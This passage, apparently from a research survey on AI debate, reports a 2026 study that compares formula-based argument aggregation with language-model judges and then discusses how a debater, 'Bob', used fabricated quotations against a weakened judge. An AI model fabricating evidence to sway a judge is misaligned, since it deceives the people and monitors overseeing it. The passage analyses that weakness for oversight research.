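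Combining argument strengths by formula can be slightly more accurate than having a model read the arguments. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) compares the two approaches on six sets of debate tasks. The formula was right 78.4% of the time, compared with 73.9% for a model that read the same arguments as text and 75.1% for a model that received them as a graph with their strengths. But the model that supplied the initial estimates reached 77.0% when it answered directly, without any arguments, so the framework added only 1.4 points.

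None of these three studies compares honest with dishonest debaters. Such a comparison would be useful for the fabricated quotations that Bob used against the weakened judge. A calculation might help by ignoring his bold type and capital letters, but it would still give full weight to a fabricated quotation unless the model that set the initial strengths checked it against Alice's solution or Alice had a turn to attack it.
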